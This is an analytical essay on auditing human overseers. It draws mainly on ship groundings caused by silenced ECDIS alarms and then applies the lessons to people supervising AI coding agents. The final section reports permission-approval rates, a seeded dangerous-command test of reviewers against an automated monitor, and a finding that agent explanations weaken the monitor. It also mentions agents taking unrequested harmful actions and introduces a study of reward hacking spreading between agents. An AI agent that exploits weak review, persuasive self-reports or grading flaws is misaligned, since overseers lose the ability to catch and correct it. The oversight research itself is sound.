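This account explains the unread letters very well but is less convincing about the second officer, who told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that to him the buoy stood for a distance travelled, so reporting it amounted to reporting the position. Even so, his answer defeated the master's check. They also argue that officers would have struggled to compare the GPS with the Loran-C receiver beside it without plotting both positions. That is true of a small error, but by a rough calculation from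 the average drift, the two longitudes would have differed by about 17 minutes of arc at 1700, which an officer could have seen from the numbers alone.

### How crews use electronic charts

After *Muros* ran aground, MAIB made no recommendations and instead began a study of how crews use ECDIS (gCaptain, 2017). The resulting report, MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), was based on interviews and voyages between February and July 2018.

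Users valued ECDIS mainly because it shows the ship's position continuously. Officers no longer have to walk to a chart table and plot it, which gives them more time to watch traffic. Nearly all masters of paperless ships said they would not go back to paper charts. Alarms were the most common source of annoyance, especially in port approaches, where they sounded so often that they distracted officers. Some crews left the alarm settings blank, some muted the sound, and some physically disabled the sounder when they could not mute it in the software. Others left the alarms on and routinely accepted them without investigating.

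*An alarming situation* (Rodyhin, 2026) describes a ship that had deliberately left its planned route on the way into port. The water was getting shallower, as everyone expected, but the electronic chart system (ECDIS) and the echo sounder raised alarms so often that the officer of the watch was pressing "Stop Alarm" almost continuously when they should have been monitoring the ship's position and the traffic.

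MAIB and DMAIB also quote a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating them. Among third officers, usually the most junior on the bridge, the figure was 60%. The study lists 15 groundings in which the set-up or use of ECDIS played a part. On eight of these ships the audible alarm was off, broken or otherwise silent.

Crews often cannot set the safety contour sensibly because charts have too few depth lines. Suppose a ship needs 11 metres of water in a channel 12 metres deep, and the chart has lines at 10 and 20 metres. If the officer enters 11, the display moves to the 20-metre line and marks the whole channel as unsafe. If the officer enters 10, water 10 to 11 metres deep looks safe although it is too shallow. The display also does not adjust for the tide, and in many regions the depth data are poor. Some crews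 had worked around the problem, and others ignored the contour.

Inspectors sometimes made matters worse. Many officers check their position by laying the radar picture over the chart, which quickly shows whether the two agree. Some said that port inspectors did not always accept this and wanted to see positions plotted by hand. According to the shipping website Maritime Cyprus, which summarised the study, crews whose official charts were on paper still navigated by ECDIS and plotted positions on the paper "for the record". An auditor who checked the paper chart would have seen work done for auditors rather than how the crew navigated.

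The study describes these habits in detail but does not measure how common they are. It also cannot show that crews with fewer alarms catch more errors, because nobody compared them with crews that had more.

*From Paper to Digital*, a later study by Hasanspahić, Brčić and colleagues, analysed survey answers collected from 154 active seafarers between December 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 84% agreed that ECDIS had made navigation safer and only 3% disagreed. Their companies almost always had a procedure for setting the safety contour (93%), but the methods varied and some were unsafe. Fewer than half (38%) agreed that modern navigation had reduced awareness and caused over-reliance, while 31% disagreed and the rest were neutral, although the article's discussion says that "most" agreed. The respondents were volunteers recruited through contacts and LinkedIn, so they may not be typical.

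The typical survey respondent strongly agreed that they knew ECDIS well enough to use it "proficiently and flawlessly". But in the earlier interviews, most users had found it difficult to explain the safety settings and alerts, so an auditor should not rely on officers' own view of their competence. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted to let only certain officers change the safety contour. That could prevent careless changes, but on *Muros* several bad settings were protected by a password.

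### Loss of skill

Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. MAIB and DMAIB reached a similar conclusion about ships. Watchkeepers are supposed to navigate by hand if the ECDIS fails, but their paper-chart skills are eroding. Most users had no formal training in detecting and diagnosing a malfunction. Some ships held drills, but these were usually just discussions around a table, because masters were reluctant to disconnect the GPS.

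These findings rest on interviews and observation, and nobody tested the same officers before and after years of using ECDIS. The simulator exercise in Odesa suggests that experienced officers keep more skill than one might fear, because most could still navigate without GPS once they knew it might fail. But they had averaged about two decades at sea, so most must have learned on paper charts. Younger officers would be a better test of Bainbridge's prediction, and in the survey by Hasanspahić and colleagues, 16% of respondents had used only ECDIS.

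### Policies that require a human overseer

A badly designed oversight job can also make a bad system easier to adopt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some of the documents restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human oversight.

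Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which has raised detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's output can even make people trust it more when it is wrong.

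If that is right, the policies do harm, because a government agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews it. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when critics objected. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. An agency that trusts an algorithm only with frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

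The evidence supports the claim that no agency should assume its overseers are effective, but not the broader claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green cites an exception, an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the medical experiments, the share of wrong advice that doctors rejected also varied widely. Green's remedy depends on evidence of how well overseers perform, so somebody still has to test them.

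### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why an organisation might keep an overseer who catches nothing. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who designed it.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators inferred the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But a clogged pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble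 for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save money.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to stopping the inquiry there when other people had at least as much influence over what happened. The trainee at Dover Coastguard who cleared *Ovit*'s alarm was in a similar position, alone on duty and untrained in the alarm procedure.

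According to the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, an effective overseer needs control over the system and information about the situation, which are also what make someone morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that withholds them therefore has an ineffective overseer and no good reason to blame that person.

### What a design audit would examine

An auditor can examine at least five parts of the job without grading the person who does it.

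| Part of the job | Question for the auditor | Example of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm load | How many alarms sound, and how many need action? | *Ovit*'s cross-track alarm responded to the slightest departure from the line |
| Independent information | Where does the information for each check come from? | All the reviewers on *Meshka* relied on one incomplete table |
| Time per decision | How long does a proper check take, and how long does the overseer have? | Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim |
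| Staffing | Is someone rested and free to check? | Nobody on *Kaami* checked the routes that the master planned |
| Cost of saying no | What happens to an overseer who refuses? | Some Polish managers prohibited overrides |

For alarms, the ratio of false to real ones matters most. Suppose a false alarm sounds ten times an hour and a real danger arises once in 100 four-hour watches. The officer hears 4,000 false alarms for every real one. Investigating each for 15 seconds would take about 17 hours, a small effort compared with losing a ship, but few people would still be investigating by the thousandth alarm, so asking for more diligence is unlikely to help. Rodyhin proposes a mode for port approaches that sounds an expected alarm once and then shows it only on the screen. The crew could not suppress critical warnings, such as the approach to the safety contour.

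The time available sets an upper limit on the detection rate. Suppose the benefits clerk has 420 minutes a day for 100 letters, and a proper check takes six minutes. The clerk can check at most 70 letters. If the errors are spread at random and the clerk approves the unchecked letters, *d* cannot on average exceed 70%, however careful the clerk is. In general, with *T* minutes for *N* decisions that each take *t* minutes to check, the limit is

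*d* ≤ *T* / (*N* × *t*)

whenever the right-hand side is below 1. A clerk who can tell at a glance which letters look suspicious may do better. But if the result is 5%, the auditor hardly needs to watch anyone work.

An auditor can make a similar calculation from staffing. Two officers sharing watches around the clock must each stand an average of 12 hours a day, and three must each stand eight, in addition to cargo work and paperwork. An auditor who knows that a ship like *Kairit* has only two watchkeepers can expect tired officers before checking their rest records.

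An auditor can often see in the software what makes it hard to refuse. At Dover Coastguard, "authorise" saved the operator work because, unlike "acknowledge", it stopped the alarm for good. The auditor could also count how many extra steps or written reasons a refusal requires, and ask what managers do when an overseer refuses often. Making refusal as easy as possible could raise the false-intervention rate, *f*, so that should not be the aim. Pressures from outside the organisation can also discourage refusal, as with the two Munich radiologists who worried about the legal risk of ignoring an AI finding.

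### The case against blaming the design

People in the same job do not all behave alike. The officers in the Odesa exercise faced the same fault on the same simulated bridge, and a small minority got through safely at the first attempt. In the British experiment, five times as many participants noticed the faulty compass after a short video on automation bias, with no change to the equipment. MAIB and DMAIB found a few expert ECDIS users among many who knew only the basics, but the experts had received thorough company training, so talent or effort alone does not explain the difference.

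Investigators have also found that crews neglected checks they could have made. MAIB concluded that the safeguards on *Muros* had been "either overlooked, disabled or ignored", as quoted by gCaptain. Nothing about the display prevented *Ovit*'s master from looking at the route before the ship sailed. Alarm overload explains silenced alarms well in a port approach but poorly in open water, where alarms are much rarer. MAIB and DMAIB found it "difficult to understand" why crews disabled or ignored them there. A crew that disconnects a buzzer for the harbour may leave it disconnected afterwards, but could still choose to reconnect it.

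The method behind the design argument also has a weakness. No ship's bridge is perfectly designed, so an investigator who looks for a design fault after an accident will nearly always find one. Lützhöft and Dekker start from the principle that people act reasonably, which makes it hard for them to find that someone acted unreasonably. An auditor cannot recognise negligence with a method that can excuse any conduct.

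Even a well-designed job can be done badly. A clerk with plenty of time, the applicant's file and full authority to refuse can still approve every letter unread. The formula for *d* gives only a maximum, and the actual rate could be zero.

Variation between people also has value, though. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls it "an indispensable asset" and argues that few of the usual design remedies would work without it. An employer who standardised a job until everyone did it identically might also stop an officer from departing from routine when something looks wrong.

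Comparing several people in the same job can help show whether missed errors stem from the person or the design of the job. If 27 of 30 clerks catch nearly all the seeded errors and three catch none, the employer should look first at those three. If all 30 catch about half, replacing any of them is unlikely to help, and the employer should look at the workload and the information on their screens.

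## Which audits could have found the problem before the ships grounded

A month before each grounding, an auditor could have seen the unsafe contour setting on *Kaami*'s screen but not the route that put *Muros* on Haisborough Sand, because the second officer had not drawn it yet. Whether an audit can find a weakness depends on how long the weakness has existed and what trace it leaves, and the four approaches to auditing differ in what they can detect.

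The table compares the audit methods for six ships. Each cell shows whether the method could have revealed a weakness, how long before the grounding, and from what trace. "F" marks a finding by official investigators, who either said that an audit of this kind had missed or could have revealed the weakness, or had already identified it themselves. "I" marks an inference from the facts of the case.

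| Ship | Records audit | On-board assessment | Remote assessment | Seeded error or drill | Design audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ovit* | Yes, at least 10 days: silent alarm (F) | Yes, up to 2 months: chief officer watched only the planned line (I) | Partly, time unknown: many cross-track alarms in the ECDIS log (I) | Yes, up to 2 months: officers misread the route check (I) | Yes, 2 years: "no alarms" on a page that listed dangers (I) |
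| *Muros* | Perhaps, time unknown: silent alarm (I) | Yes, up to 3 months: master signed plans after sailing (I) | Doubtful: probably no voyage recorder (I) | Probably, months: test route over a shoal (I) | Yes, 2 years: published fault in the same ECDIS model (I) |
| *Kaami* | Yes, 1 month: contour shallower than the draught (F) | Yes, 1 month: nobody checked the master's plans (I) | Yes, 1 month: one image of the ECDIS settings (I) | Probably, 1 month: test route over a shoal (I) | Yes, years: only two watchkeeping officers (F) |
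| *Royal Majesty* | Perhaps, time unknown: vague instructions on checking positions (I) | Yes, any earlier voyage: every plotted position came from the GPS (I) | Hardly, 33 hours: identical speeds in an automatic log (I) | Probably, any earlier voyage: simulated loss of GPS (I) | Yes, 3 years: analysis of how each part could fail (F) |
| *Manawanui* | Yes, over a year: overdue safety work (F) | Perhaps, months: unannounced changes of steering mode (I) | Perhaps, weeks: the same changes in recorder data (I) | Perhaps, months: thruster-failure drill (I) | Yes, time unknown: supervisor's unclear role (I) |
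| *NCL Salten* | Unclear: faults in the safety management system, found afterwards (I) | Unlikely: the watch alarm may have been off for one night only (I) | Perhaps, hours: only if the recorder stored the alarm's status (I) | No: an officer taking a test is awake (I) | Perhaps, time unknown: one officer alone at night (I) |

Only five of the 30 cells rest on an investigator's finding. Three of those five concern records audits, but this does not make records audits the best method, because investigators routinely collect a ship's old inspection reports and can say what the inspectors missed. They had little reason to say what a seeded test would have shown, since they had none to review on these ships.

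### What each method had to work with

A records audit might not have found the problem on *Muros*. MAIB reports that the company audited the ship in January 2016 and the Spanish Maritime Authority did so in March, nine months before the grounding. Neither found anything wrong with its navigation procedures, and there may have been nothing wrong with them as written. The manuals had step-by-step instructions for planning a route on this model of ECDIS and required the master to approve every plan. Nobody knows whether the alarm was already silent when the audits took place.

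The master usually signed plans after the ship had sailed. If the paperwork showed when he signed, an auditor with no knowledge of ECDIS could have noticed this by comparing a few signing times with departure times.

Records were much more revealing on *Manawanui*. In December 2022 a seaworthiness review gave the navy until 30 June 2023 to complete the ship's risk register and safety case, and rated the risk of leaving them incomplete as high. The work was still unfinished when the ship hit the reef, 15 months after the deadline. The chapter on military survey procedures in the navy's surveying manual was empty. The ship had not completed a work-up, the training period that prepares a crew for operations, since entering service.

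The New Zealand Defence Force's court of inquiry concluded that routine assurance should have found some of the problems with the navy's orders and procedures. An auditor who found them would have had good reason to test the crew before the ship went close to a reef, but could not have predicted from them that the crew's mistake would involve the autopilot.

Remote assessment may not have been possible on the two smallest ships, because international rules require a voyage recorder only on cargo ships with a gross tonnage of 3,000 or more. *Muros* measured 2,998 and *Kaami* 2,715. MAIB reconstructed the track of *Muros* from the position reports that ships broadcast by radio. The ECDIS on *Muros* could not reliably replace a recorder, because it occasionally crashed and lost an unknown amount of data.

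Since the grounding, *Kaami*'s company has adopted a form of remote assessment that takes less work. According to MAIB, it can now ask any of its ships for the voyage plan and images from the ECDIS at any time. One image of *Kaami*'s settings page would have let a reviewer in an office spot the unsafe contour.

The case for seeded errors on these ships rests almost entirely on inference. The strongest evidence is that *Ovit*'s officers misread the route check when inspectors showed it to them. But both of *Kaami*'s officers had passed an online test on their model of ECDIS, and MAIB found that neither could use it safely, so a test is useful only if it resembles the work.

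An audit could also have tested the people watching from ashore. Two officers were monitoring traffic and radio at Stornoway coastguard when a fishing vessel warned *Kaami* about "shoal waters". Neither heard the call, and the coastguard's own review found that neither was familiar with the word "shoal". A practice message using the word would have revealed beforehand that they didn't know it.

A design auditor could have learned a lot about *Muros* from the *Ovit* investigation. Both ships had the same model of ECDIS, with the option to highlight dangers set to "never". In September 2014 MAIB reported that this setting had almost certainly disabled the mandatory contour alarm on *Ovit*. Anyone who read this could have checked *Muros*, and the eight other ships in its fleet with the same model, more than two years before *Muros* grounded.

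After the *Muros* grounding, MAIB also tried four ECDIS models from other manufacturers. Some did not let the crew set the safety depth shallower than the safety contour, and some did not let them switch off the scan of the water ahead. A model with both restrictions would have prevented two of the three faults that silenced the contour alarm on *Muros*, but not the third, the disabled sound.

The main weakness in the design of the job on *Kaami* was the small crew, and investigators had been criticising small crews for 16 years. In 2004 MAIB recommended that Britain seek an international minimum of a master and two other watchkeeping officers on most merchant ships. It made a similar recommendation in 2014, after the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground with its chief officer asleep. Too few other countries supported the change. Even when a design audit correctly identifies a weakness, it can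 achieve nothing if nobody is willing to pay for the remedy.

MAIB thought a third navigator on *Kaami* would almost certainly have left someone other than the master free to plan the voyage. That would have made a second check possible but not guaranteed it. *Muros* had three navigating officers and *Ovit* had four, and on both ships only the planner checked the leg that crossed the shoal.

### Standing conditions and triggering errors

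Most of the traces in the table come from standing conditions, such as a silent alarm or a habit of skipping the second check, which can last for months. The error that triggered each grounding had existed for a much shorter time.

| Ship | Standing condition | Triggering error | Age of the error at the grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ovit* | Silent alarm, default contour, watch alarm off | Leg drawn across the Varne Bank | 3 days |
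| *Kaami* | Unsafe contour, silent alarms, no second check | Leg drawn across Sgeir Graidach | 1 to 2 days |
| *Royal Majesty* | GPS as the only source of plotted positions | Loose antenna cable, which nobody noticed | About 34 hours |
| *Muros* | Silent alarm, plans signed after sailing | Leg dragged across Haisborough Sand | Under 3 hours |
| *Manawanui* | Gaps in training, unclear supervision | Autopilot left on before a turn | 5 minutes |
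| *NCL Salten* | Not established | Officer fell asleep | Unknown |

MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017), the public summary of that investigation, lists the revised route as the first safety issue. It was also the only thing no periodic audit could have caught, because the second officer started work on it after midnight and was steering by it at 0025, less than two and a half hours before the ship grounded.

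A rough calculation shows how much the age of a weakness matters. Suppose inspectors visit a ship *k* times a year at random, and a weakness exists for the last *L* days before a grounding. The chance that at least one visit falls within those days is

1 − (1 − *L*/365)^*k*

With four visits a year, the chance that an inspector is on board while the problem exists is 68% for a condition that lasts 90 days, 3% for a three-day-old route like *Ovit*'s, and about 0.1% for the route on *Muros*. The inspector must also recognise the problem. If that happens half the time for a bad ECDIS setting, the 68% falls to about 34%.

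More frequent audits would hardly help with an error that is only a few hours old. Someone has to check each new route before the ship follows it, so the check has to be part of the crew's work. *Kaami*'s company now uses a voyage plan form that requires two checks. An auditor can look at whether the second person really makes the check, because a habit of skipping it would last long enough for an audit to find.

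*NCL Salten* fits this division poorly. The captain said he forgot to switch on the watch alarm that night. If so, the alarm had been off for only a few hours, and an inspector in the previous port might have found it working. If the crew habitually left it off, an assessor or a remote reviewer could have discovered this weeks earlier. The public evidence does not establish which of these happened.

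### Six markers, in order of usefulness

A good marker is much more common among overseers who catch nothing than among careful ones. Nobody has measured how often careful crews show the signs below, so their order is a judgement. The markers near the top indicate the detection rate, *d*, most directly. Those further down have more innocent explanations or usually appear too late.

1. The second check does not happen. If the master never looks at a plan, the master's *d* for errors in that plan is zero, however skilled the master is. On *Ovit*, *Muros* and *Kaami*, this left the planner's own check as the only one before the ship followed the route. A signature does not prove that a check took place, but a missing or late signature is a good reason to ask.
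2. No check is independent of the system. Plotting GPS positions, as the officers of *Royal Majesty* did, cannot reveal a GPS error. This makes *d* zero only for errors in the shared source, and the same officers may be perfectly good at avoiding other ships.
3. The settings do not fit the task. *Kaami*'s safety contour was shallower than its draught, and the depth alarm on *Royal Majesty* was set to zero. An officer who used these settings to judge danger would have had to change them, so they suggest that nobody did. A factory default like *Ovit*'s is weaker evidence, because it may only show that the officers don't know the menu. A disabled watch alarm also belongs here, but *Muros* and *Kaami* both grounded with theirs switched on.
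4. Overseers dismiss warnings and cannot say what the warnings were about. The second officer of *Muros* closed a list of 3,000 without finding the one that mattered. She did not routinely use the route check, because so many of the dangers it listed seemed trivial. Dismissing a warning is not enough on its own, since an officer in a port approach may silence an alarm and know exactly why it sounded. The auditor should ask the officer to explain the last few.
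5. Known defects go unreported. A crew that relied on an alarm would want it repaired. *Ovit*'s managers had a well-established procedure for reporting defects, but MAIB found no record that anyone had reported the silent ECDIS. The crew of *Muros* had not reported theirs either. This marker ranks low because a crew that navigates well by radar and by looking out of the window might not miss the alarm.
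6. Overseers are slow to recognise a failure. *Ovit*'s chief officer took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground. On *Manawanui*, nearly 13 minutes passed between the first failed turn and the discovery that the autopilot was on. Such delays reveal a great deal about how well someone understands the system, but before an accident an auditor will usually see them only in a drill.

These markers tend to occur together. A crew that ignores ECDIS alarms will probably have bad settings, dismiss warnings and leave the silent buzzer unreported. An auditor who finds all three should treat them as signs of one habit rather than as three separate pieces of evidence.

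### Whether the markers only look bad in hindsight

All six markers come from ships that ran aground, and ordinary habits can look reckless after an accident. One way to test a marker is to ask whether someone would have objected to it without knowing about the accident.

Before the grounding, an audit could have found that *Kaami*'s safety contour was wrong by comparing it with the ship's draught. An audit could also have identified a silent ECDIS alarm as a fault, because the rules already required the alarm to work. An audit could have found *Manawanui*'s overdue safety work too, since it had a high risk rating and a deadline long before the accident.

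Other details are weaker evidence. The second officer of *Muros* changed the route by dragging waypoints with a mouse, which MAIB calls a "quick, pragmatic and accepted method". It sounds careless once the reader knows that the ship grounded. Closing the list of 3,000 warnings is harder to judge. If the ship had arrived safely, a colleague might have seen it as a sensible way to save time.

A marker can pass this test and still be a poor predictor of accidents. Suppose 200 of 1,000 ships show a marker, and two of those 200 run aground within a year. An inspector who predicted a grounding for every marked ship would be wrong about 198 of them, or 99%.

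The marker helps predict groundings only if marked ships run aground at a different rate from the 800 ships without it. If eight of those 800 run aground, the rate is 1% in both groups and the marker is useless. If only two do, their rate is 0.25%, and marked ships run aground four times as often. An inspector with limited time would then be right to visit the marked ships first, even though nearly all of them won't run aground.

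Accidents are rare even when oversight is hollow, because several other things also have to go wrong. The expected number of groundings a year on one ship is roughly

*n* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *s*

where *n* is the number of voyages, *p* is the share of plans with a dangerous error, *d* is the detection rate of whoever checks the plan, and *s* is the chance that nothing else saves the ship. Suppose a ship makes 50 voyages a year, one plan in 1,000 crosses a shoal, and luck, the tide, the watchkeeper or the coastguard saves the ship four times out of five.

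If the person who checks the plans catches no errors (*d* = 0), the expected rate is 50 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.01 groundings a year, or one every 100 years on average. If that person catches 90% of the errors, it is one every 1,000 years. Good checking therefore prevents nine groundings out of ten, but hardly anyone on board would notice the difference, because about 78% of ships whose checker catches nothing would still go 25 years at sea without running aground.

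These inputs are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever dangerous errors are rare. A marker may correctly identify an overseer who would catch nothing, and the ship may still sail safely for decades. For the same reason, a clean safety record is weak evidence of good oversight. For example, *Ovit*'s previous passages through the Dover Strait that summer had all gone smoothly.

### What would settle the disagreement

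None of these investigations can show which audit works best, because each began after a ship had run aground. To compare the audits, researchers would have to audit many ships first and then see what happened to them.

The closest example so far is the airport study by Buser and colleagues, in which screeners' scores on false X-ray images loosely predicted the results of covert tests. The study supports one kind of seeded test in one job and does not compare that test with other audits.

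A comparison based on groundings would need a very large number of ships. In the example of 1,000 ships, four run aground in a year, two of them among the 200 marked ships. Even if the marker had nothing to do with accidents, at least two of the four groundings would involve marked ships about 18% of the time, so one year of data would be weak evidence. With 10,000 ships and the same proportions, 20 of 40 groundings would involve marked ships. Chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 45,000 tries.

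Researchers could save a lot of effort by starting with ships that ran aground. For each one, they could pick several ships of similar size and age that passed safely through the same waters that week, and record the same settings and habits on all of them. If half of the grounded ships have a silent alarm and only a fifth of the others do, a silent alarm is a real warning sign. The people who judge the settings should not know which ships ran aground, or hindsight will influence them. The comparison would be easiest for settings that the crew cannot quickly change before an inspector arrives.

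Even this would show only which markers are associated with accidents. The four approaches differ on how to recognise an overseer who would miss an error, and to settle that, researchers need to measure *d* itself. They could recruit a few hundred bridge teams and have separate auditors assess each team's records, its conduct at sea and the design of its work, without seeing one another's results. In a simulator, each team would then check routes, some of which cross a shoal, and keep a watch during which an instrument fails without warning. The test would also need safe routes and uneventful watches, to measure how often each team raises a false alarm.

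If the records auditors' ratings predicted *d* as well as the on-board assessors' did, shipping companies could avoid the cost of sending an assessor to sea. If none of the ratings predicted it, companies would have to test their officers directly. Using a simulator as the benchmark gives seeded errors an unfair advantage, since officers may behave differently in a simulator than on a quiet night at sea. Researchers could partly correct for this by also counting near misses on the teams' real voyages, such as unplanned crossings of the safety contour, which should be much more common than groundings.

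## How the audit methods apply to people who supervise AI agents

A programmer who lets an AI agent work on a project has a job much like a watchkeeper's. The agent works by itself for long stretches, is usually right, and occasionally does something that would cause serious damage if nobody stopped it. How far the evidence from ships applies to this job is open to dispute. In both jobs, people stop paying attention when a system interrupts them too often, but agents work much faster than ships and write the reports that overseers read about their work. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues lists the oversight of more autonomous agents as an open question under the AI Act.

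Much of the public data concerns Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the programmer for permission before doing either. In Baum and Laux's terms, a programmer who approves or refuses these requests is a gate, and one who turns them off and watches the agent work is a switch.

### How people answer permission requests

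Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may read plans more carefully than permission requests, but people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

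Many users have stopped some or all of the requests from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests switched off.

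Experienced users may supervise AI agents differently rather than less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring.

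That is plausible, but an interruption rate has the same weakness as an override rate. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who approve each step also have less to interrupt. The interruption rates don't measure how often either group would stop a dangerous action.

### An experiment with one dangerous request

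Anthropic also measured the detection rate, *d*, with a seeded error. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

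The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, so *d* was 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check, in which a language model, rather than a person, reviews each action. Anthropic reports the totals and the disagreements, and the other cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
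| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated check blocked 89% of the commands. Of the 116 that it let through, the testers caught six, or 5%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. A second reviewer adds little if they approve requests without examining them.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Real users refuse 3% of ordinary requests, nearly all of which are presumably safe. If the false-intervention rate, *f*, is also about 3%, a reviewer late in a session barely distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones, and the oversight is by definition nominal. The 5% and 3% figures come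 from different groups of people, so the comparison is rough.

The result resembles the simulator exercise in Odesa, where 11% of experienced officers safely handled a surprise failure on their first attempt. The tasks are too different for the similar numbers to mean much, but in both cases most people missed a single rare fault that they were competent to recognise. This is some of the best evidence that lessons from ships' bridges apply to supervising AI agents.

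The testers worked in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own projects. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% is an average across testers, a few of whom could be excellent reviewers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was about to make the automated check the default.

Its data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.

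### The ship markers in an agent's workplace

Each marker from the groundings has a plausible counterpart for people who supervise agents.

| On a ship | With an AI agent | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the second check | Code goes into use although no person has opened it | The code is for a throwaway experiment |
| Every position comes from the GPS | The reviewer reads only the agent's own summary, or relies on tests that the agent wrote | The reviewer will see the result directly, for example on a web page |
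| The safety contour does not fit the ship | Blanket permissions stay on after the task that needed them | The agent works in an isolated copy where it can do no damage |
| The officer cannot say what the last warning was about | The reviewer cannot explain the last approval | It was one of dozens of routine requests |
| The crew never reports a silent alarm | A monitor stops sending alerts and nobody asks why | The team relies on another monitor |
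| The crew is slow to recognise a failure | Days pass before anyone tries to undo a harmful action | The effect appeared late |

Auditors should check settings earlier for agents than for ships. *Ovit*'s officer could still have seen the shoal even though the alarm was silent. A blanket permission removes the decision, so the *d* of a person acting as a gate is zero for every action the permission covers. An auditor can also read these rules in minutes. But about half of Claude Code's command-line users have written some rule, so having one barely distinguishes careless reviewers from careful ones. The auditor has to ask what the agent could damage under that rule.

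Response time, the last marker, is also more useful for auditing people who supervise AI agents. Crews seldom run aground, so an auditor can rarely time their response outside a drill. Agents often make small mistakes, and the logs record when each one happened and when somebody reversed it.

### How supervising an agent differs from standing a watch

*Ovit*'s chief officer had about 25 minutes to identify the buoys around the Varne Bank. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and one programmer may be running several agents at once.

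Suppose a colleague needs 20 minutes to review the code an engineer writes in a day without agents, and that agents let the engineer produce 45 times as much. If review time grows in proportion, the review will take 20 × 45 = 900 minutes, or 15 hours. A colleague with two hours to spare could check at most 13% of the code. The real limit is probably higher, because some code is quick to check and AI can do part of the reviewing, but the colleague couldn't close a gap that large just by being more conscientious.

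An agent's account of its work is also more persuasive than a position on a GPS screen. Anthropic's automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic let it read the explanations and the command output too, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Explanations may sway people too. The physicians in the skin-disease experiment gave up right answers far more often when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. An auditor should therefore ask whether reviewers look at the agent's changes before reading its summary.

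Anyone can look up the depth of Haisborough Sand, but many of an agent's errors cannot be checked against any such measurement. A deleted database is easy to notice, but the deletion is an error only if the user did not want it. Whether a program's design will cause trouble next year is a matter of judgement. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check correctly rated an action as risky but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Seeding avoids part of this problem, but it cannot cover errors on which experts would disagree.

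Other differences make the auditor's work easier. Software can log every command an agent runs and the exact text the reviewer saw, whereas a voyage recorder captures the ECDIS screen only at intervals. A replay needs no simulator, and a seeded request takes almost no resources. However, Manheim and Homewood caution that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened. Logs also don't show whether a reviewer understood the request they approved.

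Many of an agent's actions can also be undone. Anthropic estimates, using Claude's own classifications, that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API appear irreversible. Checking work afterwards is therefore more useful than it is on a ship, where a check has to happen before the ship runs aground.

### How one accepted cheat can spread

Undoing an action may come too late if other agents have already copied it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

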